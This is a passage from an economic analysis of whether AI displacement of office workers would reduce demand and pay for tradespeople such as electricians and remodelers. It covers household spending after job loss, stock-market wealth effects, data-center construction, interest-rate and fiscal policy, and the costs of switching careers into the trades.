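The Danish ratio, a spending cut of 30 cents for each dollar of lost income, adjusts for the size of the loss. The 6 percent cut in the Chase data is a bad guide for this household because the Chase households had lost about a fifth of their income, while this one loses four-fifths once severance ends. The table compares a couple who follow the Danish ratio with one who change nothing and one who cut $2,000 a month as soon as the job ends.

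| Month | Take-home income | Savings if spending stays the same | Savings with a cut of 30 cents per dollar lost | Savings with $2,000 cut from month 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,500 | $55,000 | $55,000 | $57,000 |
| 2 | $10,500 | $56,000 | $56,000 | $60,000 |
| 3 | $1,950 | $48,450 | $51,015 | $54,450 |
| 4 | $1,950 | $40,900 | $46,030 | $48,900 |
| 5 | $1,950 | $33,350 | $41,045 | $43,350 |
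| 6 | $1,950 | $25,800 | $36,060 | $37,800 |
| 7 | $7,500 | $23,800 | $34,960 | $37,800 |
| 12 | $7,500 | $13,800 | $29,460 | $37,800 |
| 18 | $7,500 | $1,800 | $22,860 | $37,800 |

With the Danish ratio, the couple cut their spending by $2,565 a month starting in month 3. They can't cut the mortgage, so their other $5,500 of spending falls by almost half. The $900 for the house is one of the easiest things to give up, so elective projects are most likely to stop in month 3, when severance ends. Some work would continue, since urgent repairs such as a leaking pipe can't wait, and average home-improvement spending in the Chase data barely fell while people were on benefits.

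The couple do not resume their house projects after the new job starts. They take home $3,000 a month less than before, and they cut their spending by 30 percent of that loss, or $900, which is what they used to spend on the house. Even with that cut, they spend $1,100 a month more than they earn, and their savings run out a little over three years after the layoff.

If she ended up driving for Uber on $45,000, as in Citrini's story, she would take home perhaps $3,200 a month. The mortgage, tax and insurance alone would exceed that by $800, so the couple would have to sell the house or find a second income.

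### Temporary and permanent losses

The couple who change nothing are being reasonable if she is sure to get her old salary back. Four months on benefits cost them $34,200 in income. Spread over the next 20 years, that is about $140 a month, which they could save by eating out a little less. They would still have $25,800 in the bank when the new job began, and the bathroom fitter would lose no work.

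When a pay cut lasts, savings can only delay the adjustment. With $3,000 less coming in every month, the couple have to spend at least $2,000 less, and the sooner they start, the more of their savings they keep. A household that knew on the first day that the old salary was gone for good would cancel the remodel that week.

People who lose a well-paid job rarely know whether the loss of income is temporary or permanent. A manager whose skills have lost their value may spend months assuming that the next interview will go well. That assumption can easily be wrong. In the Danish data, the wage gap two years after the layoff was still almost half its original size. The gap persists in other countries too, and for some workers it never closes. If professionals mistake a permanent loss for a temporary one, tradespeople will see little change in demand for a couple of quarters and then a sharp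 drop, which is the delay Citrini describes.

The long-run cut in spending is usually smaller than the immediate loss of income. In a Canadian survey, households that suffered a permanent layoff ended up consuming 4 to 10 percent less than households on temporary layoff that knew when they would be called back. The cuts were near the top of that range for older workers and those with long tenure. These averages cover all kinds of workers, most of whom found new jobs while their skills were still in demand.

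The drop in spending can also outlast the unemployment. Malmendier and Shen (2018), in *Scarred Consumption*, found that people who had lived through times of high unemployment, or had been out of work more themselves, spent significantly less in later years.

Homeowners spent about $510 billion on improvements and maintenance in 2023. If one million households like this one stopped spending their $10,900 a year completely, that total would fall by about 2 percent. If they cut by the 24 percent in the Chase data, it would fall by about half a percent. Matching the 17 percent fall of the Great Recession would require around 8 million such households to stop completely, equal to a quarter of all white-collar jobs on the Burning Glass count. Remodelers in Seattle or San Francisco could suffer much more than the national figure suggests, but cuts by displaced workers alone would have to be very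 large to cause a national slump in the trades.

### Cuts by people who still have jobs

Worried employees could reduce the trades' income more than displaced ones do, because there are more of them. Suppose 100 professional households each spend $900 a month on their homes. If two of them lose a salary and stop spending completely, the trades lose $1,800 a month. If the other 98 cut back by only 5 percent to build up savings, the trades lose another $4,410 a month.

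Citrini assumes that this kind of caution spreads, but past evidence suggests a smaller effect. A Boston Fed paper, *Impact of Occupational Unemployment Risk on Household Spending*, used two long-running national surveys and found that rising unemployment in people's occupations had no large effect on their spending. Stephens, in *Job Loss Expectations, Realizations, and Household Consumption Behavior*, found that workers who thought they might lose their jobs were more likely to lose them. Yet when they did, their consumption fell about as much as that of workers who had not expected to lose theirs. If they had cut back in advance, the later drop should have been smaller.

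Professionals' mood in 2026 fits the pessimists' account better than their spending does. In January, after Amazon cut 16,000 corporate jobs, Axios' *It's a feel-bad job market for high-earning professionals* (2026) described the highest earners as the gloomiest group. By June, Quartz (2026) reported that fear of rising unemployment had outpaced layoffs and was concentrated among educated, higher-income Americans, whereas in March 2020 every income group had shared it. But in July, the Bank of America Institute (2026) found that spending by the top 5 percent of earners was still growing faster than their after-tax pay.

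Rising share prices probably explain part of that, and they may be hiding some caution. The older studies are also a limited guide because they mostly measure the ordinary risk of a spell out of work, and a sensible person might respond to that risk by saving a little more. An analyst who thinks the whole occupation will be gone in five years faces a permanent loss, and the sensible response is to cut spending now, while still earning a salary. If many professionals reached that conclusion while the stock market was falling, remodelers could lose much of their work before most of the layoffs happened.

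## Whether the money saved on salaries is spent, and whether it reaches the trades

The money employers save on salaries can make up for the remodels that displaced workers cancel only if the people who receive it spend it, and spend some of it on the trades. Customers probably spend most of what they save from lower prices, but it is less clear how much of the money that goes to profits is spent.

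### What shareholders spend

The best measurements come from Sweden, which taxed wealth until 2007. To collect the tax, the authorities recorded every share and fund that each household owned outside its retirement accounts. Di Maggio, Kermani and Majlesi (2020), in *Stock Market Returns and Consumption*, used these records for 1999 to 2007 to measure how a household's spending changed when its shares rose in price or paid bigger dividends. They calculated spending as income minus what the household added to its savings.

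A household that sells shares to buy a car would distort this comparison. The researchers therefore predicted each household's gains by assuming it still held the shares it had owned in earlier years. They also left out shares in the household's own industry, because a good year there could raise both its pay and its wealth.

The wealthiest 30 percent spent about 3 cents of each dollar they gained from rising share prices. The bottom half spent 23 cents, but it owned less than 7 percent of the shares. Every group spent 40 to 60 cents of each extra dollar of dividends. This difference is hard to explain if people are fully rational, because a dividend takes money out of the company and so lowers the value of its shares. Di Maggio and his co-authors think people treat dividends and price gains as separate sources of income and see dividends as the steadier one.

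How a company passes on the money it saves on salaries affects how much of that money is spent. American companies often buy back their own shares, which gives the remaining shareholders a higher share price but no cash. When the Swedish study came out, more than half of American households' shares were in retirement accounts. Dividends paid into those accounts usually stay invested, so an American dividend probably leads to less spending than a Swedish one.

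The 3 cents applies to a much larger sum than one year's profit. Ignoring taxes, the accountant's $100,000 salary became $30,000 of software costs and $70,000 of profit. If the firm pays out the $70,000 as dividends and its owners spend as Swedes do, they spend $28,000 to $42,000 of it. If the owners gain through the share price instead, the gain is larger because investors will expect the saving to recur every year. At 20 times annual profit, investors would value it at $1.4 million. The owners would then spend $42,000 a year at 3 cents per dollar, or $14,000 at 1 cent.

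By this arithmetic, owners spend 20 to 60 cents of each dollar of lasting profit. Imas assumes 20 cents, the bottom of that range, and even the top is well below what most employees spend. Share prices rise when investors begin to expect the savings, which may be years before anyone loses a job, so some of the spending that should make up for future layoffs may already be happening.

### Whether that spending reaches local businesses

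Rising share prices can be a sign that the economy is about to improve, so a national spending boom after a stock rally does not prove that shareholders caused it. Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek (2021), in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy*, avoided this problem by comparing American counties. They estimated each county's stock wealth mainly from the dividends on its residents' tax returns. When the market rises, residents of a county with many shareholders gain more than residents of a county with few. If shareholders spend some of their gains, local businesses should grow faster in the county with more shareholders.

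Chodorow-Reich and his co-authors studied about 2,900 counties over 23 years and found that local payrolls rose after residents' shares gained value. For every $100 million gain, payrolls were about $2.2 million a year higher seven quarters later, or 2.2 cents per dollar of new wealth. Jobs in shops, restaurants and hotels increased most clearly, while jobs in factories, farms and mines, which sell mainly to other places, did not. From these figures, they estimate that people spend 3.2 cents a year of each extra dollar of stock wealth.

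Most of this evidence is about local services, but some of it concerns the trades directly. Employment in home building rose a lot, and so did new building permits. Employment also rose among specialty trade contractors, a category that includes electricians and plumbers. That rise was smaller but statistically significant, and the paper mentions it only in a footnote, without giving a figure. Heavy construction, such as road building, showed no increase. One would expect this pattern if shareholders were spending on houses.

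Stock gains from AI may help tradespeople less than the gains in the study did. In the study, share prices rose for many reasons. If they rise because companies are replacing office workers, the counties with the most shareholders may also have the most layoffs. A remodeler in Seattle could gain one client whose shares have risen and lose another who has been laid off.

The location of the owners matters too. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) compares two sets of assumptions about automation. Consumption ends up lower than without automation when few domestic households own the gains, displaced workers retrain badly and old equipment loses its value. It ends up higher when ownership is broader and productivity gains are bigger. A rough comparison with American data puts the United States near the boundary between the two outcomes.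 Because prices in the model are fully flexible, its losses come from falling wages and a smaller capital stock, not from a lack of customers.

### Why a small share of a large gain matters

American households' stock holdings rose by $10.71 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Federal Reserve data that Peck and Phillips (2026), in *AI wealth effect*, report. It was the largest quarterly gain since at least 2017. Estimates of how much of such a gain people spend differ by a factor of four:

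- RSM's figure is about 0.8 cents per dollar.
- The Harvard economist Jason Furman now puts it at about 1 cent since the pandemic, as Baker (2026), in *Mysteries of the AI Bubble*, reports. Furman points out that consumption is not an unusually large part of GDP, despite the huge rise in share prices.
- EPI's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S* uses 2 cents. EPI is the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington.
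- Two economists, Bigot and Espic, estimate 2.7 cents in a paper for the Banque de France. They attribute about half of the 2 percent growth in American consumption in 2025 to the stock market, according to Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), a post on an economics blog.

The table applies these estimates to the second-quarter gain, assuming the gain lasts. Spending on home improvement and repair was $609 billion in 2023, equal to about 3 percent of consumer spending, so the last column assumes that shareholders spend 3 cents of each extra dollar they spend on their homes.

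| Estimate | Cents spent per dollar of gain | Extra spending a year | Of which on homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSM | 0.8 | $86 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Furman, as Baker reports | 1.0 | $107 billion | $3.2 billion |
| EPI | 2.0 | $214 billion | $6.4 billion |
| Bigot and Espic | 2.7 | $289 billion | $8.7 billion |
| Chodorow-Reich and colleagues | 3.2 | $343 billion | $10.3 billion |

A household in the top fifth spends about $10,900 a year on its home. At that rate, one exceptional quarter on the stock market could replace the work contractors would lose if 240,000 to 940,000 such households stopped that spending completely. Employers cut about 700,000 white-collar jobs, net, between April 2023 and late 2026. On these numbers, the trades as a whole have probably gained more from the stock market so far than they have lost from the decline in office work, even if only part of the rally is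 due to AI.

The 3 percent share may be too low. Baker suggests that part of the missing consumption is in housing, because the national accounts treat buying a home as investment. They treat major home improvements the same way, so a shareholder who spends $60,000 of her gains on a new kitchen may add nothing to measured consumption, even though the money goes to a contractor. If Baker is right, the low estimates understate what remodelers get from rising share prices.

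### Data centers

The other route from AI profits to the trades is construction. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) estimates that American companies now spend about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP, on data centers and the computing and communications equipment inside them. Its main finding, calculated with the Federal Reserve's large economic model, is that this building boom has raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage point.

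Imports explain most of the difference. When a company spends $1 billion on foreign-made servers, the purchase counts as American investment but is subtracted from GDP as an import. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. Furman assumes three-quarters of this excess went abroad. Imports made up close to 90 percent of spending on computers and about 80 percent of spending on communications equipment, but only about 10 percent of spending on construction.

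The last figure matters most for electricians, because the wiring of a building in Virginia can't be imported. But the same shares average out at 75 percent only if construction accounts for less than a fifth of the extra spending, or at most about $80 billion a year. If a third of that paid workers on site, at $100,000 each including benefits and overhead, it would support about 270,000 jobs, or 2 percent of the 14.1 million trade jobs in the broad count. Both the third and the $100,000 are guesses, so the real number could be quite different.

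Even a small total can matter a lot to a few occupations. Data centers need many industrial electricians, pipe fitters and cooling technicians in the same place at the same time, but they don't need tile setters. Residential electricians may also gain if colleagues leave to work on data centers, because fewer people then compete to rewire houses. In that case, homeowners pay more for the same work, and some put it off.

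Meanwhile, spending on nonresidential construction other than data centers and power fell 13 percent over the past year, after adjusting for costs. Spending fell by 22 percent on factories and by 13 percent each on offices and warehouses. Private nonresidential construction totals about $750 billion a year. If the types that shrank make up $500 billion of that, spending on them fell by about $75 billion, close to the upper limit for what data centers have added. Some electricians now wiring data centers may just have moved from factory work.

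The boom may have caused some of this shrinkage. Furman argues that the American economy was already at full employment, with inflation above the Fed's target, when the extra demand arrived. In that situation, the Fed keeps interest rates higher to hold inflation down, which reduces borrowing for houses and other buildings. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), adds that data centers have raised the prices of some goods, such as memory chips, by enough to raise overall inflation. Because they contribute to higher interest rates, data centers can reduce work for remodelers in other states.

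### The stock market or the building sites

EPI's overview argues that the stock market is supporting American spending more than data-center construction is. It estimates that AI-related investment added 0.76 percentage points to growth in the first half of 2025, compared with an average of 0.4 points from 2007 to 2019. AI might explain the difference of about 0.35 points, before imports are subtracted. Data-center buildings were only about 0.1 percent of GDP, so even growth of 40 percent a year added 0.04 points. The estimate predates much of the AI investment boom.

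The stock market also matters in Furman's newer simulation, which estimates that AI has raised GDP by about 0.6 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Stock gains account for half of the effect on GDP and about two-thirds of the effect on unemployment. A week after the simulation came out, Baker reported an estimate that people spend only 1 cent of each dollar of stock gains. If he is right, the stock market's effect could be no larger than that of construction.

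The two sources of demand benefit different tradespeople. Homeowners in Seattle and San Francisco spend stock gains on new kitchens, while companies building data centers pay for electrical work on large sites, many of them far from expensive suburbs.

### What happens when the building slows

The amount of trade work on data centers depends on how fast companies are building them, and hardly at all on how many already exist. If companies keep building at the same pace, electricians keep their jobs but no additional jobs are created. If companies stop building, most of the jobs disappear, even though the finished data centers keep running.

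Furman estimates that if both the building boom and the stock gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter point lower in the second, which is far from a recession. The Econbrowser post similarly treats a fall in construction as a limited risk, because lower investment would also reduce imports. It describes the stock market and the uncertainty a disorderly fall would cause as greater risks.

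Imports protect the trades from a slowdown less than they protect the economy as a whole. Most of the loss from canceled server orders falls on foreign factories, but about 90 percent of the loss from a canceled building stays in the United States. Using Furman's import shares, construction could account for up to two-thirds of the domestic part of the boom, though less than a fifth of the whole. A slowdown that barely affects GDP could still put many industrial electricians out of work at once. Those who return to wiring houses would compete with residential electricians, who had benefited from their absence.

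It is uncertain how much remodelers would lose if share prices fell. Baker calculates that a 30 percent fall in the market would destroy about $24 trillion of wealth and, if people spent 3 cents less for each dollar lost, cut spending by $720 billion a year, or a little over 2 percent of GDP. At 1 cent, the cut would be $240 billion. Both estimates are probably too high, because they imply a market worth $80 trillion, part of which belongs to foreigners. EPI counts only the $40 trillion that households hold and expects a fall of about a quarter to cut spending by $200 billion, or 0.65 percent of GDP. *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (2026), by the Atlanta Fed economists Mitra and Rapach, projects "substantive declines" in consumption if the S&P 500 falls by 25, 35 or 50 percent. In mid-November the index was about 5 percent below its recent high, according to Marketplace's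 *A falling stock market could put a dent in consumer spending* (2026).

The effect of a crash on remodelers would depend as much on its cause as on its size. If share prices fell because AI was less useful than investors had hoped, fewer office workers would lose their jobs, and remodelers would keep clients they might otherwise have lost. But AI could be very useful and still earn little for its owners if competition forced AI companies to sell it cheaply. EPI's economist calls that "an amazingly good outcome" for ordinary people in the long run, because prices would be lower. In the short run it could be the worst case for remodelers, because companies would still replace staff while shareholders got poorer. Weaker demand for data center financing would help a little by lowering the interest rates on home loans.

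### When lost income in one industry hurts the others

Even if owners spend too little, plumbers won't necessarily lose work when accountants do. *Macroeconomic Implications of COVID-19* (2022), by Veronica Guerrieri, Guido Lorenzoni, Ludwig Straub and Iván Werning, analyzes under what conditions shutting one part of the economy also reduces demand for the rest.

In an economy of 100 workers, each earns $1 and spends half of it in restaurants and half on everything else. Fifty work in restaurants and fifty elsewhere, and each group sells $50 worth. Then the government closes the restaurants. The restaurant workers have no income and, if they have no savings and can't borrow, they stop spending. Other businesses lose $25 in sales, but their own workers still have the $25 they used to spend in restaurants. If they spend all of it on other goods, other businesses still sell $50 and nobody else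 loses a job. If they save some of it until the restaurants reopen, the other businesses have to lay people off too.

In general, demand falls in the open industries if people are more willing to postpone spending than to switch to other goods now, that is, if the elasticity of substitution over time exceeds the elasticity of substitution between industries. This condition is exact when people can fully insure each other against losing their income. When workers who lose their income can't borrow, as in the example, the condition is easier to meet because their spending disappears as well.

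But automation raises output, whereas a shutdown destroys it. Nobody could eat in a closed restaurant, but clients still get their accounts when software prepares them, and more cheaply. The accountant's former pay goes to someone else, as profit or as lower bills. The effect on plumbers therefore depends on whether the people who receive that money spend it, and how much of it they spend on plumbing, rather than on whether people with jobs switch from meals to other goods.

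Savings and insurance still matter, as they did in the pandemic. But automation can cause a shortage of demand even in an economy with only one product, where a shutdown could not. Guerrieri and her co-authors show that in such an economy, a loss of output never reduces demand by more than it reduces supply. Automation lets firms produce more while workers can afford less, so some goods can go unsold.

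### How lower interest rates turn saving into building

Money that owners save can still be spent. They put it in banks, bonds and shares, and firms can borrow it to build things. Suppose a warehouse costs $10 million and would earn $600,000 a year. At an interest rate of 7 percent, the loan costs $700,000 a year and nobody builds it. At 5 percent, the loan costs $500,000 and the builder makes $100,000 a year. When people want to save more than firms want to borrow, the central bank can cut rates until enough projects become worthwhile.

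Lower interest rates help the trades more directly than most other industries, because much borrowing is for buildings. A new 30-year mortgage of $600,000 costs about $4,070 a month at the rate of early November 2026, and would cost about $3,220 at 5 percent. The $850 difference is almost as much as the product manager's family used to spend on its house each month.

Rate cuts can fail for several reasons. People can switch to cash, which pays zero interest, so central banks can't push rates far below zero. Firms that expect no customers may not borrow, however low the rate, which is why investment fails to absorb owners' savings in Imas's worst case. And banks often turn down displaced professionals, so lower rates mostly encourage spending by people who still have incomes.

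Interest rates are far above the floor. Peck and Phillips report that the yield on ten-year government bonds jumped above 5.30 percent around the start of October. For now, inflation limits the Fed more than the floor does.

### A model of monetary and fiscal policy for AI

In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (2026), Luca Fornaro of the Universitat Pompeu Fabra and Martin Wolf of the University of St. Gallen describe an economy in which 90 percent of people are workers who spend everything they earn. The other 10 percent own the capital and value wealth for its own sake, so they save a larger share of their income as they get richer. In their model, AI increases the number of tasks that machines can do.

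In one model, output starts at 100. Workers receive 60 and owners receive 40, which the owners spend on consumption and new equipment. AI then raises owners' share of income from 40 to 43 percent. If the central bank leaves the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) unchanged, owners still want to spend 40. Output therefore falls to 93, the level at which 43 percent of it equals 40. Meanwhile, potential output, which is what the economy could make if everyone who wanted a job had one and firms invested accordingly, rises to 110.

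| | Before AI | After AI, real interest rate unchanged | After AI, full employment in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 93 | 110 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 40 | 47 |
| Workers' income | 60 | 53 | 63 |

In the middle column, workers get a smaller share of a smaller total. If the labor share fell from 56 to 46 percent, as Citrini describes, the same formula would give a 19 percent drop in output, somewhat more than Imas's simple formula gives. In the last column, the central bank sets interest rates so that everyone who wants a job has one. Workers' income falls at first because firms need years to build the equipment required to benefit from the technology, but workers end up about 5 percent richer than before AI.

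Early in the transition, firms want fewer workers, so full employment requires lower real wages. Employers rarely cut pay in dollars, so real wages fall through rising prices. If the central bank prevents this inflation, unemployment rises instead. The real interest rate consistent with full employment rises during this phase because firms are investing heavily, and later falls below its starting level.

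The floor on interest rates matters in that later phase. In one simulation, the real return on bonds starts at about 0.5 percent, and the rate needed for full employment eventually drops below zero. The central bank can't cut rates that far, so unemployment persists and firms invest less, which reduces what the economy can produce. American rates are probably well above that starting point now, so a slump of this kind would require a bigger shift of income to owners or a much lower starting rate.

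Fornaro and Wolf recommend subsidizing wages or cutting taxes on labor. This lowers employers' costs, which reduces inflation, and raises workers' income, which supports demand. By their formula, a subsidy of 5 percent of the wage bill, paid for by a tax on owners, would bring workers' share back to 60 percent. A small subsidy would not affect the pace of automation, whereas the tax on automated tasks that Falk and Tsoukalas propose would slow it. The subsidy encourages investment in a slump, but at full employment it pushes up interest rates and reduces investment.

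The paper calls its calibration "highly speculative" and doesn't predict a slump. Its model has only one product, so it can't show whether the extra demand would reach a roofer. The initial investment boom would probably help builders of factories and data centers. Remodelers would gain more from the later years of low interest rates, if their clients still had incomes to borrow against.

### Whether governments can replace lost spending

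Citrini's memo is pessimistic about policy. In its scenario, firms lay people off because software does the work for less, not because they lack cheap credit, so rate cuts do little. The government's finances weaken at the same time, because it relies heavily on taxing pay and more people need its help.

EPI's economist, like Noah Smith, takes nearly the opposite view. If the income from higher productivity isn't spent, governments can use ordinary monetary and fiscal policy to make up the difference. In this account, the long slump after 2008 lasted because governments cut spending too early, and economists already know that governments should raise unemployment benefits, food aid and payments to families with children in a recession.

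Citrini is right about jobs but mostly wrong about spending. Cutting interest rates will not make a product manager's old skills worth $180,000 again. But laid-off households can spend government checks whatever the reason for the layoff, and the United States can borrow or tax profits to fund them. If two million households each lost $100,000 a year, replacing all of it would cost $200 billion a year, or about 0.6 percent of GDP, which is expensive but possible. It is less certain whether Congress would do this every year for people who used to earn more than most voters. EPI's economist is confident about the methods but less confident about the politics. American benefits that rise automatically in a recession are weak, and recent cuts to food aid and Medicaid have weakened them further.

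Replacing total spending also doesn't mean replacing spending on the trades. If the government gave $100 billion to low-income families and they spent it in the same proportions as other consumers, about $3 billion would go to home improvement and repair. The real figure would be lower because many low-income families rent. Unemployment benefits do more for the trades, since they kept up home-improvement spending in the Chase data. But they would keep laid-off professionals remodeling their homes only if states raised the caps on benefits, which would mean paying the most to people who had earned the most.

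Public construction spending reaches tradespeople more reliably. If the government spent $100 billion on renovating schools, almost all of it would go to contractors, though they would spend much of it on materials. The work would suit commercial electricians, plumbers and roofers, but a company that fits luxury bathrooms would have to learn to bid for school contracts.

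## Whether displaced workers enter the trades, and what that does to pay

Even if spending on the trades holds up, established tradespeople can lose income if newcomers share the work. In the two-good model, adding ten newcomers to a group of twenty tradespeople was enough to cancel the whole raise that AI brought. The model assumes that people can change occupation at no cost. In practice, people who switch usually lose pay, often for many years, which affects how many displaced office workers would try a trade.

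### What losing a career costs

The best-known measurements come from *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993), which tracked the earnings of Pennsylvania workers in the 1980s who had been with one employer for at least six years. To separate layoffs from resignations, the study focused on workers who left firms that had shrunk by at least 30 percent. It compared them with people who kept their jobs.

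Workers who left at the end of 1981 had earned an average of $21,868 a year in the late 1970s (in 1987 dollars), $2,804 less than the comparison group. In 1986 they earned $19,759, which was $8,008 less than the comparison group. If the gap would otherwise have stayed the same, the layoff was still costing them $5,203 a year in 1986, or 24 percent of their late-1970s pay.

People who found a new job in the same industry also had large earnings losses, which suggests that part of a long-serving employee's pay depends on the particular employer. The estimate leaves out the quarter of displaced workers who never appeared in the state's wage records again. Including them would add about 15 percentage points to the loss, though some had probably moved away or started a business. Three-quarters of the displaced workers came from manufacturing, so this is only indirect evidence about accountants.

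Men laid off when unemployment is high lose about twice as much pay as men laid off when it is low. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Davis and von Wachter (2011) used Social Security records to add up men's losses over the 20 years after a mass layoff, giving less weight to distant years. Men lost an average of 1.4 years of their old pay if they were laid off when unemployment was below 6 percent, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. The sample was men under 50 who had held the job for at least three years, according to NBER's *Recessions and the Cost of Job Loss*. For someone earning $180,000, like the product manager in Citrini's story, the losses would be about $250,000 and $500,000. Unemployment passes 10 percent in that story, so the larger figure would apply.

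Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, attribute 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss to new technology. According to their Stone Centre summary of the same name, they used online job ads to measure how much each occupation's demand for computer and software skills grew between 2007 and 2017, then compared this with the earnings of people who had lost jobs in those occupations. Displaced workers lost the most where these requirements had grown fastest, mainly because they had to leave the occupation for jobs that still used their skills but paid less.

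That pattern suggests displaced workers are unlikely to enter the trades, at least at first. A bookkeeper who can't find another bookkeeping job will probably look for work where her skills still count, such as running a dentist's front desk, before she considers plumbing. She would turn to a trade only if the front-desk jobs had also disappeared or paid too little.

The most recent estimate comes from Goldman Sachs economists, who followed more than 20,000 Americans through four decades of technological change. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*, reports that people displaced from occupations that technology was shrinking tended to move into more routine jobs. Over the next ten years, their real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who were never displaced, and 5 points less than those of other displaced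 workers. Young, urban and college-educated workers lost about half as much as the rest, because they changed occupations more easily.

Nobody has a comparable figure for professionals displaced by AI, because there have been too few of them. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds no economy-wide displacement in payroll records up to June 2026, and the shortfall among young workers does not appear among experienced ones.

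### Who could change occupation

Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre of the research group GovAI tried to measure which workers would cope best with losing a job to AI. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, score 356 occupations, which cover about 96 percent of American workers, on four things:

- how much money the typical worker could get at quickly, leaving out homes, cars and businesses
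- how closely the occupation's skills match those of other jobs, with more weight on large and growing occupations
- how many jobs there are per square mile where its workers live
- what share of its workers are 55 or older, which lowers the score

They put the four measures on a common scale, average them with equal weight, and rank the occupations. A score of 22 means that the average worker in that occupation is better placed than 22 percent of American workers. The table lists some of these scores beside a measure of AI exposure, which is roughly the share of a job's tasks that a language model could greatly speed up.

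| Occupation | Exposure to AI | Score | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | 385,000 |

Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million work in occupations that score above the median. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of the workforce, work in occupations that score in the bottom quarter, and most of them do clerical work. Accountants and computer programmers are well paid but score only moderately, because their skills are specialized or their workforce is older.

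The scores are less reassuring for professionals than they look. Financial analysts score 99 partly because their skills match many other jobs, but many of those are office jobs that AI could also affect. Manning and Aguirre concede that a technology that made whole sets of skills redundant would change their assessment. They also warn about crowding, such as when displaced clerks move into child care and change the prospects of everyone already working there.

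The scores suggest that the people with most reason to switch to the trades are the least able to. An analyst with savings can hold out for another office job, while a clerk may not find one and has less money to live on during training. Age also makes switching harder. One study in Manning and Aguirre's review found that older people who lost jobs were less likely to retrain, move or change occupation, and another found that those aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find work again than those aged 35 to 44. In addition, most secretaries are women, and women hold very few jobs in the building trades.

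Retraining could make switching easier, but the evidence from federal programs is mixed. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compared people who received publicly funded training with similar people who got only job-search help. For trainees from AI-exposed occupations, training was worth about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 a quarter in 2022–2024. Most of the gain came from moving to less exposed work. These trainees were often customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025), so the result may not hold for lawyers.

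*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) is more pessimistic. Using 23 million records from the same federal program, it finds that people rarely moved into work that was harder to automate. Many went back to their old field, and some of the wage gains may just be a recovery from an unusually bad period. Both results can be right if few people change fields and those who do gain a lot.

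### Apprenticeships, licenses and the first year's pay

Most electricians learn through a four- or five-year apprenticeship, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electricians*. Each year usually includes 2,000 hours of paid work plus classes, and in most states electricians must then pass a test to get a license. EBSCO's *Plumber and Pipe Fitter* describes a five-year apprenticeship run by the main pipe trades union, with 216 classroom hours a year. Neither trade requires a college degree.

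Trade work is physically hard. Electricians stand and kneel for long periods, work in cramped spaces or at great heights, and may lift parts weighing 50 pounds. A fit 30-year-old can get used to that, but a 55-year-old accountant may not.

Low starting pay is a bigger obstacle for professionals. Plumbers' helpers earned an average of $43,730 in May 2025 and painters' helpers $42,440, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The product manager's family in the earlier example pays $48,000 a year for its mortgage, property tax and insurance, more than a helper earns before tax. A claims adjuster on the average $80,470 would take a 46 percent pay cut to become a plumber's helper, while a customer service representative on $46,590 would take a 6 percent cut.

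Whether the training pays off depends on what else the person could earn. Suppose an apprentice electrician makes $43,000 in the first year and gets a $5,000 raise each year. In the fifth year the apprentice makes $63,000, about the median for electricians. The table compares these earnings with those from staying in another job at constant pay.

| Pay in the other job | Gain or loss after four years of apprenticeship | Gain or loss in each later year | Apprenticeship pays off |
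|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | +$2,000 | +$13,000 | in year 4 |
| $60,000 | −$38,000 | +$3,000 | in year 17 |
| $70,000 | −$78,000 | −$7,000 | never |

On money alone, a trade attracts people whose next-best job pays about $50,000, a group that includes many clerks but few analysts. If AI pushed down pay in the remaining office jobs, the group would grow to include people who now earn much more. But a 45-year-old whose best alternative paid $60,000 would not come out ahead financially until age 62.

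Even well-off households often lack the savings to cover several years of lower pay, so many people would need a partner's salary to get through an apprenticeship.

### Entry and pay so far

Employers often say they can't find enough skilled tradespeople. They have an interest in saying so, because more recruits would keep their labor costs down. Data center investors have a similar interest. Fortune reported in May 2026 that Jon Gray of the investment firm Blackstone predicted a "huge boom" in blue-collar jobs while a data center company Blackstone owns was hiring for 30,000 roles.

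Trade groups also present pay favorably. The National Association of Home Builders' *Highest Paid Occupations in Construction in 2025* (2026) puts median pay in construction at $61,370, compared with $50,980 for all workers. But the construction figure includes managers, accountants and sales staff, and the official median for construction trades workers alone is $58,150.

If a shortage of tradespeople were severe, their pay should be rising faster than prices. One test is to compare wages in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics* for May 2023 and May 2025, a period when consumer prices rose by a little under 6 percent.

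| | May 2023 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median pay, electricians | $61,590 | $63,190 | +2.6% |
| Median pay, heating and cooling mechanics | $57,300 | $61,010 | +6.5% |
| Median pay, power-line installers | $85,420 | $95,320 | +11.6% |
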